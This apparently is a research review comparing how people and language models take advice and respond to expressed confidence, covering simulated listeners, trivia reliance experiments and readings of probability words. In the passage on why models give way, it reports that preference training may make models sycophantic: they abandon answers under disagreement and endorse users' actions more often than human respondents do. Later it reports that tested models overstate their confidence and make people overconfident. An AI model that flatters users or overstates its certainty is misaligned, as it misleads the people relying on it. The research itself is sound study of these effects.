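The exception is *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), which gave 800 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, a task that 764 people had already done. Each player chose one of nine locations, and going further brought a larger reward but a higher risk of capture by a predator. After 120 rounds alone, players formed pairs for another 60. In each paired round, both players predicted their partner's choice and then made their own. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the result.

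To estimate how much a partner's view counted, Okada and colleagues fitted a model in which the attraction of each location is a blend:

attraction = w × closeness to the partner's predicted choice + (1 − w) × own preference

A w of 0 means that the player ignores the partner, and a negative w means that the player moves to counteract them. The average w was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents, and 42 per cent of the agents had a w of zero or below. Although w resembles a weight of advice, it describes a player's preference rather than the share of the distance that the player moves toward the advice. The partner also wasn't an advisor and had no better information to offer.

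Judged only by their final positions, the agents compromised at least as much as people did. The more cautious agent in each pair moved 0.67 of a position towards its partner and the bolder one moved 0.36. Among people, the more cautious partner moved 0.34 and the bolder one 0.54. The agents started further apart on average, which gave them more room to move, and becoming bolder also brought larger rewards. Okada and colleagues conclude that agents were more likely to compromise when doing so increased their rewards.

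Round by round, however, agents responded less to their partners than people did. For each position that separated them from their partner, people moved about 0.37 of a position closer in the next round, while agents moved 0.08. People also tended to move towards a partner who had just moved towards them, but agents showed no detectable tendency to do so. Simulated listeners given repeated advice could likewise reach a plausible final position without responding to what the speaker did along the way.

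The set-up may partly explain why these agents held on to their own preferences. Okada and colleagues gave each agent a persona with a stated attitude to risk, because without one the agents' risk preferences varied only about half as much as people's. That attitude stayed in the prompt throughout the task. The agents had also played 120 rounds alone before meeting a partner. By contrast, a listener in an advice experiment usually has only a single number or rating to defend.

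### Why do models give way?

The simplest explanation is that many simulated listeners have no first opinion to hold on to. In the hidden-answer condition, removing the first answer roughly doubled the rate of change in three of the four models, which is good evidence for this. The *LACIE* listener is an extreme case because it never answers the question itself. But a missing opinion can't be the whole explanation, because Rieger and Roesler's agents had first estimates and seldom kept them, and Pohl and colleagues supplied every participant's true first rating.

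How the prompt presents the first opinion may matter as well. Pohl and colleagues gave the models the first rating as a fact about the person they were simulating. That may be more like an answer attributed to another model, which Kumaran and colleagues found did not make a model less likely to change its answer. If so, putting the participant's rating into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply should make the simulation less likely to change it. This would be easy to test. The GPT-4o results suggest that it wouldn't work for every model, and it could make others change their ratings too little.

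A model may also know the right answer. If a prompt assigns it a participant's mistaken estimate and the advice is closer to the truth, the model has a reason to move that the participant lacked. *LACIE* removed answers from the text to prevent a similar problem. A model may also know how best to combine two estimates. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gave models experiments designed to reveal human biases and found that large, advanced models often answered questions about beliefs rationally. A rational listener would average its own estimate with that of an equally accurate advisor, which means moving further than most people do.

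However, knowledge should make a model resist bad advice as well as accept good advice, and the latitude experiment shows little resistance. Gemma 3 12B got about three-quarters of such questions right at the first attempt, yet opposing advice changed 85 per cent of its hidden answers. Even if it corrected every mistake, at least 60 of those 85 percentage points must have come from abandoning right answers. Knowledge of the right answer also cannot explain why models revised their ratings of universal basic income so often.

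Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training may be responsible. Developers commonly train models to give answers that people prefer, which can encourage the models to agree with the user. Cheng (2026) found that models asked for personal advice endorsed people's actions 49 per cent more often than human respondents did. According to Stanford (2026), the study covered 11 models and included 2,000 prompts based on Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. Approving of a user's conduct differs from giving up an answer because a third party disagrees, but both could come from the same training.

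The more direct evidence for this explanation is weak. Pohl and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages of training, and found no general trend in how accurately the versions simulated people. That counts somewhat against the idea that the later stages are responsible, but the study measured overall accuracy, not how often each version changed its opinion. Kumaran and colleagues point out that a model that was simply agreeable should also overreact to support, and theirs hardly did. Llama 3.3 70B revised its opinions more often than people in one study but gave a partner less weight than people did in another. A fixed tendency to agree can't explain both results unless the task or the prompt also had an effect.

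Pohl and colleagues suspect that models trained to follow instructions tend to take an action whenever the prompt mentions it, but they did not test this. Their set-up may have encouraged it. The researchers asked human participants why they had updated or kept their opinion, but they describe the models' task as including "a reason for belief change". If the models' prompt used similar words, it implied that a change had taken place.

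An experiment described in PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* gives this idea some indirect support. In a game about choosing prizes, people accepted a default option about 88 per cent of the time, while several models accepted it 99 to 100 per cent of the time. People followed random suggestions early in the game 35 per cent of the time, and many models followed them much more often. Random suggestions contain no information, so knowledge can't explain why models accept them. Accepting a default also doesn't require a change of mind. Models may therefore tend to accept whatever suggestion the prompt contains, which in an advice experiment is usually the advice.

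The second prompt in the latitude experiment always included the sentence "You can change your original answer if you want", but this invitation alone was not enough to change Gemma 3 12B's answers. The model never changed a visible answer when the advisor said nothing. The invitation might still strengthen the effect of advice, but the experiment can't show whether it does because it had no condition without the invitation.

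Whether a model holds on to its position also depends on the role the prompt assigns it. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* found that giving models extensive information about a user made them more likely to abandon their position under challenge when they were acting as a social peer, but more willing to question the user's assumptions when they were giving advice. A simulated listener receives advice, so results from models acting as advisors may make it look more independent than it is.

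Pohl and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could rerun the simulations with instructions that give equal prominence to keeping the first rating and changing it. If the models then kept their first ratings about as often as people did, much of their apparent readiness to change would have come from the original prompt.

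## Why does a confident advisor persuade people?

People often take an advisor's confidence as a sign of knowledge, a rule of thumb that psychologists call the confidence heuristic. It works when confident people know more and have no reason to pretend. People judge an advisor less favorably for seeming unsure, but they often accept, and sometimes prefer, advice that presents the outcome itself as uncertain.

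### When is confidence worth following?

Thomas and McFadyen proposed the heuristic in 1995 using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result depends on what others choose. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with two friends choosing a restaurant. Ava's sister has eaten at both places and told her which is better, while Ben knows nothing about either. Both friends would enjoy the better restaurant more, but they would hate to miss the meal because they disagreed. Ava will probably sound more confident than Ben, so he does well to defer to her even if she gives no reason.

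The theory of the confidence heuristic assumes that people express confidence in proportion to the strength of their information, and that listeners find confident statements more persuasive. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that people who behave this way and want the same outcome will reliably reach the best joint decision. They thought the heuristic was most useful when people can't share their information directly, as when a face just looks familiar, and can only convey the strength of that information by how they speak.

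An example shows why following the more confident person can help. Suppose two people must choose between two options, one of which is right. Each has private evidence that is either strong, pointing to the right option 90 per cent of the time, or weak, pointing to it 60 per cent of the time. Both kinds are equally common, and the two people's evidence is independent. Either person alone would be right 75 per cent of the time. If they compare answers, they can follow the more confident person when they disagree and toss a coin if they are equally confident. They will then be right 90 per cent of the time when at least one of them has strong evidence, which happens in three cases out of four, and 60 per cent of the time otherwise. Their overall accuracy is 82.5 per cent. If they couldn't tell whose evidence was stronger and tossed a coin over every disagreement, their accuracy would be 75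 per cent, so the whole gain comes from honest expressions of confidence.

If one of them always sounds certain, the pair's accuracy falls to about 79 per cent, but the bluffer wins 80 per cent of their disagreements instead of half. Bluffing therefore hurts someone who shares the listener's goal but benefits someone who only wants to win the argument. If both bluff, confidence carries no information. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last another five years. The dealer may well know more than the customer, but the customer has good reason to ignore the dealer's confidence.

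Pulford and colleagues tested the theory on pairs of students who earned money together. In their first experiment, 56 students tried to pick a suspect from nine photographs. On most trials, one member of each pair had a good computer-made likeness of the suspect and the other had a poor one. They could talk but couldn't see each other's picture. Each received 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed. In a pilot study without discussion, people with the poor likenesses chose the right face only 7 per cent of the time. In the experiment, students with the poor likenesses chose it 60 per cent of the time after talking to a better-informed partner.

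The effect was larger in a second experiment, in which 82 students judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. The member with strong evidence persuaded the partner on 86 per cent of trials, compared with 8 per cent for the member with weak evidence. These students deferred far more than people in a typical judge-advisor experiment, but they earned nothing unless they agreed, and they had not stated a first answer. The researchers deliberately did not ask for one, because stating it might have made the students less willing to change their minds.

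These experiments varied people's evidence, not their confidence, so the better-informed partner may have persuaded the other by giving better reasons. This is a serious problem with the faces, because students described ears and eyebrows at length. It is less serious with the shapes, because there was little to describe and in some conversations one person just suggested "A" and the other agreed.

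### Preferring the overconfident forecaster

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Price and Stone separated confidence from knowledge more clearly. They asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisors who had each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. The moderate advisor was reasonably well calibrated, and the extreme advisor was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the extreme advisor in all three experiments. According to *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), a Wake Forest University press release that preceded publication, the two advisors judged about the same number of the 24 stocks correctly, and two-thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

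Suppose each advisor calls 18 of the 24 stocks correctly. The moderate advisor always claims 75 per cent confidence, which gives a calibration error of zero, while the extreme advisor always claims 95 per cent, which gives an error of 0.20. An investor who trusted the extreme advisor's stated confidence would stake too much on every forecast without picking any more winners.

Preferring a confident advisor can be reasonable. A forecaster who knows nothing about a stock should stay close to the average chance of a rise, so a forecast far from the average is normally a sign of information. Here the experimenters had made sure that more extreme forecasts didn't reflect more information, and students could have seen this from the advisors' equal records. But in the third experiment, the advisors' confidence influenced how many forecasts students thought each had got right. If people misjudge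 the records in the confident advisor's favour, those records are less likely to correct their first impression, although clear feedback about overconfidence can undo the advantage.

Price and Stone measured which advisor students would prefer to hire, not how much they used the advice. Pulford and colleagues point out that such studies have typically used imaginary decisions with no money at stake. The preference also varies between people. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students who enjoy thinking were more drawn to the extreme advisor, while *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. These results may be compatible, since enjoying thinking and being reflective are different traits, but they make it hard to say how a "thoughtful" reader would respond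 to confidence.

The same work on reflective thinkers found that an advisor who makes several forecasts can seem more expert by being less confident on average, if their confidence varies more from one forecast to the next. This makes sense because varying confidence suggests that the advisor can tell easy questions from hard ones.

### Uncertain advice and unsure advisors

Gaertig and Simmons doubted that people dislike uncertainty in itself, and *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018) reports their 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In many of them, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games with the help of good advice taken from betting markets. The researchers varied whether the advisor began with "I am not sure, but" and, separately, whether the advice gave a definite or an uncertain result. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice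 was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the advisor seemed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020).

The table summarises the effect of each wording, mostly as quoted in *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's blog post about the study.

| Wording | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure but…" before the advice | Lower than without it |
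| "I am very confident that…" before the advice | Higher than without it |
| "There is a 57% chance that" the team will win | Higher than a definite prediction |
| "There is about a 57% chance that" the team will win | Higher than a definite prediction |
| The advisor is a stated percentage "confident" that the team will win | Same as a definite prediction |
| The team "will probably win" | Lower than a definite prediction |
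| A range of points instead of one number | No lower than a definite prediction |

Participants were also no less likely to follow the uncertain advice in their own predictions. In two further studies, participants chose between advisors. When one advisor gave a definite prediction and the other an approximate chance, more than four in five people preferred the approximate chance, whichever advisor gave it. The share choosing the second advisor was 82.4 per cent when that advisor gave the chance and 16.2 per cent when that advisor gave the definite prediction.

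A later paper, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), measured the uptake of advice more directly in 12 studies. Its 17,615 participants made a forecast, saw another from a statistical model or a human advisor, and were paid for accuracy. In nine studies, participants decided for each question whether to submit their own forecast or the advisor's. Two other studies used the weight of advice. In every study, some people saw only a best guess, such as 45 points in a football game, while others also saw a range, such as a 75 per cent chance of between 30 and 60 points.

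In all but one of the studies, people followed the advice more when it came with the range, although some of the differences were too small to rule out chance. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that someone who claims to know exactly what will happen isn't very credible, and that people can also use a range to see when their own guess is implausible. The ranges came from real data and were reasonably wide, so the studies didn't test how people respond to an advisor who gives a falsely narrow range, and Gaertig and Simmons cite earlier evidence that people tend to choose advisors who give more precise estimates.

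Much of the apparent conflict with the confidence heuristic disappears once we separate uncertainty about the event from an advisor's uncertainty about their own knowledge. "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" is a confident statement about a game that nobody can predict, while "I am not sure" describes what the advisor knows. The same percentage earned higher ratings than a definite prediction when it described the game, but not when it described the advisor's confidence. The word "probably" fits this explanation less well, since it seems to describe the game and still lowered the ratings. Perhaps people hear it as a hedge when no number comes with it.

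This distinction doesn't explain Price and Stone's result, because their moderate advisor also gave probabilities and students still preferred the extreme one. But Price and Stone compared bolder probabilities with more cautious ones, whereas Gaertig and Simmons compared probabilities with flat predictions. Someone could prefer a forecast of 80 per cent to one of 60 per cent and still find it more believable than a flat prediction. In a laboratory study by Gaertig and Simmons, people's preference for uncertain over certain advice was stronger when the stated probability was higher, which supports this reading.

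The designs differ in other ways that could matter. Price and Stone's students judged two advisors on a series of forecasts, while each piece of advice in Gaertig and Simmons's prediction studies came from a different person. Sports fans also know that favourites sometimes lose, so they may accept an advisor who is 57 per cent sure of a result more readily than one who is 57 per cent sure of the capital of Estonia. When a question has a definite answer that someone could know, doubt about the event is much harder to separate from doubt about the advisor. Most questions that researchers put to language models are of this kind.

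### What do people do with a model's confidence markers?

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, measured how often people rely on a model's answer when they can see only how confident it sounds. Participants played a trivia game in which an AI agent's reply broke off after a confidence marker, such as "I'm certain it's". They could rely on the hidden answer or say that they would look it up later. Relying on it earned points if the answer was right and lost points if it was wrong, while choosing to look it up scored zero. Participants knew that the points did not affect their pay.

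The markers were phrases that nine language models, now several generations old, had produced most often in earlier tests. The researchers sorted them into strong, moderate ("I believe it's") and weak ("It could be"). In one experiment, 50 people in the United States saw questions from five subjects. The table gives the reliance rate, the share of trials in which participants used the agent's answer.

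| Subject | Strong marker | Moderate marker | Weak marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 90.1% | 58.5% | 14.6% |
| Abstract algebra | 87.0% | 59.8% | 12.0% |
| Philosophy | 89.1% | 52.7% | 6.2% |
| World religion | 83.9% | 51.0% | 6.8% |
| Law | 83.3% | 49.6% | 7.3% |

The differences between markers are enormous, while those between subjects are fairly small. People relied somewhat more on answers about mathematics and algebra. Zhou and colleagues think this may be because people see machines as good at calculation. People may also have doubted that they could look up an answer in abstract algebra and understand it. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) repeated the task with language models in place of people and also examined how strong the evidence is for the differences in the human data. Under their main assumptions,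 only eight of the 30 possible comparisons between two subjects with the same strength of marker showed a difference clearly distinct from zero. All eight compared mathematics or algebra with one of the other three subjects.

A reliance rate measures how often people relied on an answer, not how likely they thought it was to be right. If the reward for a right answer equals the penalty for a wrong one, relying is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Someone who takes "I'm certain it's" to mean a 70 per cent chance should then rely on it every time, as should someone who takes it to mean 99 per cent. The rate of about 85 to 90 per cent after strong markers could therefore come from people with quite different beliefs about how reliable those markers are.

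Because the answer was hidden, participants couldn't notice if it was absurd, compare it with what they remembered or follow the reasoning behind it. The marker was nearly the only information they had, so the task probably exaggerates the effect of markers in ordinary use. The *LACIE* listener also judges answers with their content removed. Participants gave no first answer, so the task can't measure egocentric discounting. Looking something up also took them no effort.

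Zhou and colleagues also left out plain statements such as "The answer is" because earlier work had found that people usually rely on them. The omission matters if models often state wrong answers plainly, since a reader then has no marker to respond to. Wang and Hu note that the published record contains neither the participants' individual choices nor the marker that accompanied each question, so researchers can't tell how much people differed from one another.

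Small changes of wording within each category also seem to matter. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists reliance rates for individual phrases in an earlier version of the task. People relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 per cent of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52 per cent, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68 per cent and "I am certain it's" 96 per cent. All the rates are multiples of 4 per cent, which suggests about 25 responses to each phrase. If so, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" is four responses and could easily be chance, unlike the gap between "not sure" and "certain".

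### When people can read and check the answer

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 participants eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could check other sources, and most also saw full answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In two conditions, half of its answers also expressed doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but it seems"). The researchers assigned the doubt at random, so it appeared in both right and wrong answers.

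When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people were less confident in its answers and less likely to agree with them, and their own answers became more accurate. An exploratory analysis attributed the improvement to less overreliance, as people accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The doubt gave no clue to which answers were wrong, so if people had rejected hedged answers at random, they would have lost as many right answers as they avoided wrong ones. They must have used something else to tell the answers apart, most likely because the doubt prompted them to think or check.

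Doubt expressed in general terms had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This pattern fits Gaertig and Simmons's distinction between an unsure advisor and an uncertain matter. But a significant result for one wording and a non-significant result for another is weak evidence that the two differ, and other research on grammatical person is mixed. *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) reports in its title that the personal form is less credible even when it expresses certainty. Kim and colleagues, however, cite marketing research in which hedges such as "I feel like" were more persuasive than "It feels like". The effect of the first person may depend on whether the speaker is recommending something, as with "I feel like", or warning the listener, as with "I'm not sure".

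A model can also state its confidence as a number. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people yes-or-no reasoning questions and recorded their answers and confidence. One group then saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and another saw the answer with the model's stated confidence. Everyone could then revise their answer and confidence.

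Before seeing a model's answer, people in a similar experiment were right 66 per cent of the time and rated their confidence at 70 per cent, so they were only slightly overconfident. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, depending on the condition, but their confidence rose more. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 4.2 points when people saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. Showing the model's confidence mainly made people surer of themselves, since it brought no significant gain in accuracy over showing the answer alone.

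These increases in accuracy and overconfidence occurred only among people who had started with below-median confidence. That fits the evidence that people who are sure of their first answer take less advice. The less confident group did not discount the models' weaker answers enough. When a model's stated confidence was 80 to 90 per cent, its answer made people considerably more overconfident but no more accurate.

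Thomas and McFadyen's theory helps explain why these readers went wrong. It requires confidence to be proportional to knowledge, and Sun and colleagues found that this was only partly true of the models they tested. In most models, more confident answers were more often right. But all five models overestimated their accuracy, by amounts ranging from 20 per cent for o1 to 60 per cent for GPT-3.5, and their average confidence was similar even though their accuracy differed widely. A reader could therefore learn something by comparing the confidence of two answers from one model, but very little by comparing confidence between models.

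### Confidence without confidence markers

An advisor can also seem confident without saying how certain they are. In Pulford and colleagues' third experiment, pairs of students compared shapes either face to face or by instant message. Strong evidence was equally persuasive either way, so tone of voice and facial expression can't have been essential. Timing may have conveyed confidence instead. Students with strong evidence suggested an answer first on 73 per cent of trials, and students who went first more often also persuaded their partners more often, even when their evidence was weak. This correlation doesn't prove that speaking first caused the persuasion, but it suggests that people may respond to cues that a list of confidence markers would leave out.

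A friendly tone affects people's impressions of an agent more than their reliance on it. Zhou and colleagues had 50 people play the trivia game with two agents that used the same markers, one of which began half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The greetings increased the agent's perceived warmth by 33 per cent and its perceived competence by 8 per cent, but reliance by only 1.7 per cent. Zhou and colleagues also report that reliance differed by 30 per cent between people who saw the greeting agent as more competent and those who saw it as less so. This doesn't show that a greeting can raise reliance by 30 per cent, because both groups played with the same greeting agent.

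Detail is harder to classify, because a detailed account of a model's uncertainty can make the model look more trustworthy. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, showed 192 people GPT-4o mini's answers to eight difficult medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading over individual words, with darker red for words the model had been less likely to produce.

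The shading over individual words made people agree with the model more often than when they saw no uncertainty display. The other two displays did not increase agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. Scores for the reasoning steps also made people less likely to search the internet or check the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. People may have taken the detailed display as evidence that the model, or someone, had already checked the answer. Or the shading could have reassured them because most words looked safe, even if the key claim was wrong. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because each level of detail used a different graphic and a different way of calculating uncertainty.

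None of these experiments tested the effect of answer length alone. Villavicencio and colleagues kept the text the same in every condition, Kim and colleagues changed little more than the hedge, and Zhou and colleagues hid the answer. A longer explanation might persuade people because it sounds knowledgeable or because it gives good reasons. Separating these two effects would require answers that differed in length but were equally likely to be right and gave equally good reasons.

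The speaker's usual level of confidence is also an implicit cue, because it changes what an explicit marker means. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues had 50 people answer the same 30 geography questions with two agents. The confident agent used 10 strong and 20 moderate markers, while the hesitant agent used 20 moderate and 10 weak markers. People relied on the moderate markers about five percentage points more often when the hesitant agent used them. For "I'm pretty sure it's", the difference was 20 per cent.

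People may have reasoned that "pretty sure" means more from an agent that usually says "maybe". The scoring could also have produced the effect. Looking everything up earned no points, so a player who wanted a positive score had to accept some answers without looking them up, and the hesitant agent never expressed more than moderate confidence.

Despite this, the published rates imply that people used about 67 per cent of the confident agent's answers and only 41 per cent of the hesitant agent's. They rated the confident agent as more competent, at 3.35 out of 5 against 2.45, and 74 per cent were willing to work with it again, compared with 40 per cent for the hesitant agent. The hesitant agent therefore had more influence per moderate statement but less overall. A simulated listener that reads each answer in isolation, as the one in *LACIE* does, would judge the same moderate statement the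 same way whichever agent made it.

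## Do model listeners respond to expressed confidence as people do?

Model listeners usually accept more answers when the speaker sounds surer, as people do, but the size of the effect often doesn't match that in people. In a simulation of the trivia game, every model responded less to confidence markers than people had. Models that grade or compare finished answers tend instead to penalise expressions of doubt that human graders ignore.

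### The trivia game with models in place of people

Wang and Hu gave open models the 90 questions that Zhou and colleagues published, 18 from each of five subjects. As in the human game, each model saw only the opening of the agent's answer and could either rely on the agent or look up the answer. Each prompt also named the agent's specialty.

Wang and Hu collected the choices in two ways. In the first, four small models wrote out either RELY or LOOK_UP. The output was partly random, so the same prompt could produce different decisions. Each model went through the questions 48 times, with strong, moderate and weak markers in the proportions people had seen.

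The second method used three larger models and one of the small ones, and it recorded probabilities instead of decisions. The prompt labelled the two options A and B, and Wang and Hu compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each letter as its next output. Models can favour an option because of its letter or position, so Wang and Hu asked every question twice, with the options swapped, and averaged the results. A model that gave "rely" a probability of 0.6 as option A and 0.4 as option B scored 0.5. Averaging was necessary because swapping the options changed the rates of the two largest models by about eight points on average.

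The table averages the published rates over the five subjects. The last column gives the difference between strong and weak markers, in percentage points.

| Listener | Method | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Game | 86.7% | 54.3% | 9.4% | 77 |
| Mistral Small | A/B | 42.9% | 33.2% | 11.1% | 32 |
| Qwen 72B | A/B | 35.1% | 22.4% | 0.3% | 35 |
| Qwen 32B | A/B | 32.1% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 32 |
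| Qwen 7B | A/B | 11.8% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 11 |
| Qwen 7B | Sampled | 10.0% | 12.7% | 0.0% | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | Sampled | 19.9% | 14.5% | 1.1% | 19 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | Sampled | 93.4% | 93.3% | 77.0% | 16 |
| Qwen 0.5B | Sampled | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |

The three larger models responded less than half as much as people to the difference between strong and weak markers. They relied on answers that opened with a weak marker about as rarely as people did, but they relied on answers that sounded certain far less often. Phi 3.5 mini accepted about three-quarters of the answers that people almost always chose to look up, while Qwen 0.5B looked everything up.

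Mistral Small was the most accurate model under the A/B method, but its rates differed from the human ones by 22.5 points on average. Choosing every answer by coin toss would have given an average error of about 27 points. The other three models tested this way had larger errors than that, at 30.9 points for Qwen 72B, 35.5 for Qwen 32B and 43.5 for Qwen 7B.

The set-up could explain part of the shortfall. People judged all 90 answers in one sitting, so they could compare "I'm certain it's" with the weaker phrases they had already seen and trust mainly the strongest ones. The models received each marker in a new conversation, with nothing to compare it to. Giving a model the whole game in one conversation would show how much this matters.

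### How a listener can rank well and still be far off

Qwen 72B's reliance rates had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the human rates. This means that the model and people ranked the 15 combinations of subject and marker in a similar order, from most to least relied upon, but it doesn't measure how close the rates themselves were. A listener that relied half as often as people in every combination would have a perfect correlation of 1, even though its rates would be off by 25 points on average.

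The order of the markers is also easy to get right, because the human rates for strong, moderate and weak markers don't overlap. A rule that assigned one rate to each type of marker and ignored the subject would therefore reach a correlation of 0.94. Qwen 72B did worse than this rule because the subject distorted its responses to the markers.

Whether the level matters depends on the use. A developer who only wants to know which of two phrasings people would trust more needs a model that ranks them correctly, and can correct a uniformly low level by choosing a lower cut-off for acceptance. In Mistral Small's results, the lowest average for a strong marker was 33.4 per cent and the highest for a weak marker was 14.5 per cent, so a cut-off between them would separate the two in every subject. No cut-off would work as well for Qwen 72B, which gave strong markers in law an average of only 1.8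 per cent. Someone who wants to predict how many readers would believe a wrong answer needs an accurate level, and none of these models provides one.

### Reacting to the subject instead of the marker

The subject of a question often affected the models more than it affected people. After a strong confidence marker, people relied on answers about college mathematics 6.8 points more often than on answers about law. For Qwen 72B, the difference was 53.4 points.

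Wang and Hu measured this across all 30 comparisons between two subjects with the same type of marker. Mistral Small's differences were off by 8.3 points on average and Qwen 72B's by 19.6. Assuming no difference between subjects would have given an error of only 4.6 points, and a simulated repeat of the human experiment gave 3.5. Among the small models that wrote out decisions, Qwen 0.5B had the lowest error, because a listener that rejects everything shows no difference between subjects.

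Counting how often a model got the direction of a difference right can also mislead. Qwen 7B was right on seven of the eight comparisons that are clear in the human data, but all eight involve mathematics or algebra, so a model with only a general preference for mathematical questions would have got all eight right.

A subject could affect a model through the questions or through the agent's stated specialty. To separate the two, Wang and Hu paired each question with all five specialties, so a specialist in algebra might answer a question about religion. They tested three models, and the table shows how often two of them relied on answers with strong markers when the questions were about world religion.

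| Agent's stated specialty | Qwen 72B | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.5% | 17.6% |
| Algebra | 3.1% | 16.4% |
| Philosophy | 21.0% | 37.8% |
| Religion | 42.8% | 49.0% |
| Law | 2.8% | 31.0% |

Across the five subjects, a matching specialty raised reliance after a strong marker by an average of 13.3 points for Mistral Small and 23.7 for Qwen 72B. Wang and Hu's average over all the questions does not show this effect in Mistral Small. The model relied on the mathematics and law agents almost equally overall, because it relied on each agent more for questions in that agent's specialty and less for others.

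Trusting a specialist more on their own subject is sensible, and people might do the same. Zhou and colleagues' participants saw only matching specialties, so there is no human figure for comparison. The crossover shows that a few words about the agent can change a model's reliance as much as a confidence marker does. When Wang and Hu also added "I'm happy to help!" to the agent's reply, reliance rose by 9.2 points for Mistral 7B and by less than four for the other three small models. The same greeting raised people's reliance by 2.9 points, although on different questions.

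### What personas change

Wang and Hu also asked the four small models to answer as eight kinds of people, each briefly described by their familiarity with trivia, habit of checking answers and experience with chat assistants. Three of the models changed little, but Phi 3.5 mini's average error fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, lower than Mistral Small's.

Phi improved because it became more cautious, mostly after weak markers. Its reliance fell from 77 to 35 per cent after weak markers but only from 93 to 82 per cent after strong ones, which widened the gap from 16 to 47 points. But the caution was uneven across subjects. After weak markers, Phi now relied on 54 per cent of answers about religion and 19 per cent of those about philosophy, compared with about 7 and 6 per cent for people. Its error on the differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2 points.

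The improvement also depends on an arbitrary mixture of personas. Wang and Hu used the eight descriptions equally often, but nobody knows how common each type was among the 50 human participants. A different mixture could have produced a different average, so a developer could bring the rate closer to a human rate by changing the mixture, without making any simulated person more realistic.

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer exam questions in different roles and estimate how many they would get right. The models stated higher confidence as an "expert" and lower confidence as a "layman", although their accuracy hardly changed. Their confidence also varied with the persona's race, gender and age along stereotyped lines. The models were judging their own answers, not someone else's, but personas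 may well affect their trust in other people's answers along the same lines.

### How far do these results reach?

The human rates come from one experiment whose published record is incomplete, so Wang and Hu had to assign the markers again for the sampled decisions. This makes differences of a few points between subjects hard to interpret. It matters much less for the main result, because chance variation among 50 people is unlikely to turn a 35-point gap into a 77-point one.

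The choice of models is a more serious limit. Wang and Hu tested no frontier models. All the models they used date from 2024, and the largest, which they ran in compressed form, has 72 billion parameters. Newer models might do much better, but the best evidence for this comes from a simpler task, in which models convert words that express uncertainty into numbers.

### Models read the words much as people do

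Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked 94 people what a speaker meant by 14 expressions such as "likely" and "almost certain". In a typical item, a woman believed it was unlikely that her boss had two pets, and participants judged how probable she thought it was. They could not know the true answer, so they had to rely on the wording. Ten models did the same task.

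A response's score was the percentage of people who gave the same number for that expression. Always choosing the most popular number would have averaged 27.6. Individual people averaged 17.6, while Gemini scored 25.4 and GPT-4 scored 24.4. Seven of the ten models matched the human population significantly better than a typical person did.

This doesn't make those models better simulations of individual people, because typical answers score higher and people disagree about what "likely" means. The models' answers varied less than people's, and for GPT-4 this remained true when the researchers allowed more randomness in its output. A hundred copies of such a model would agree on a sensible reading of "likely" but would not reproduce the answers of readers who take it to mean 60 per cent or those who take it to mean 90.

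Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, repeated this kind of test with 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and compared the answers with an older summary of 20 human studies. The models put the 11 expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They read most of the others as somewhat more probable than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 per cent for models and 37 per cent for people. Human readings may have shifted since the original studies, which could account for some of the difference.

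Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used probability words consistently. They gave it a probability, asked for a word that described it, and then asked separately what probability the word meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original probability by 4.5 points on average. Mistral 7B's differed by 27, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Some of the smallest models in the trivia game may therefore have failed because they handle these words poorly.

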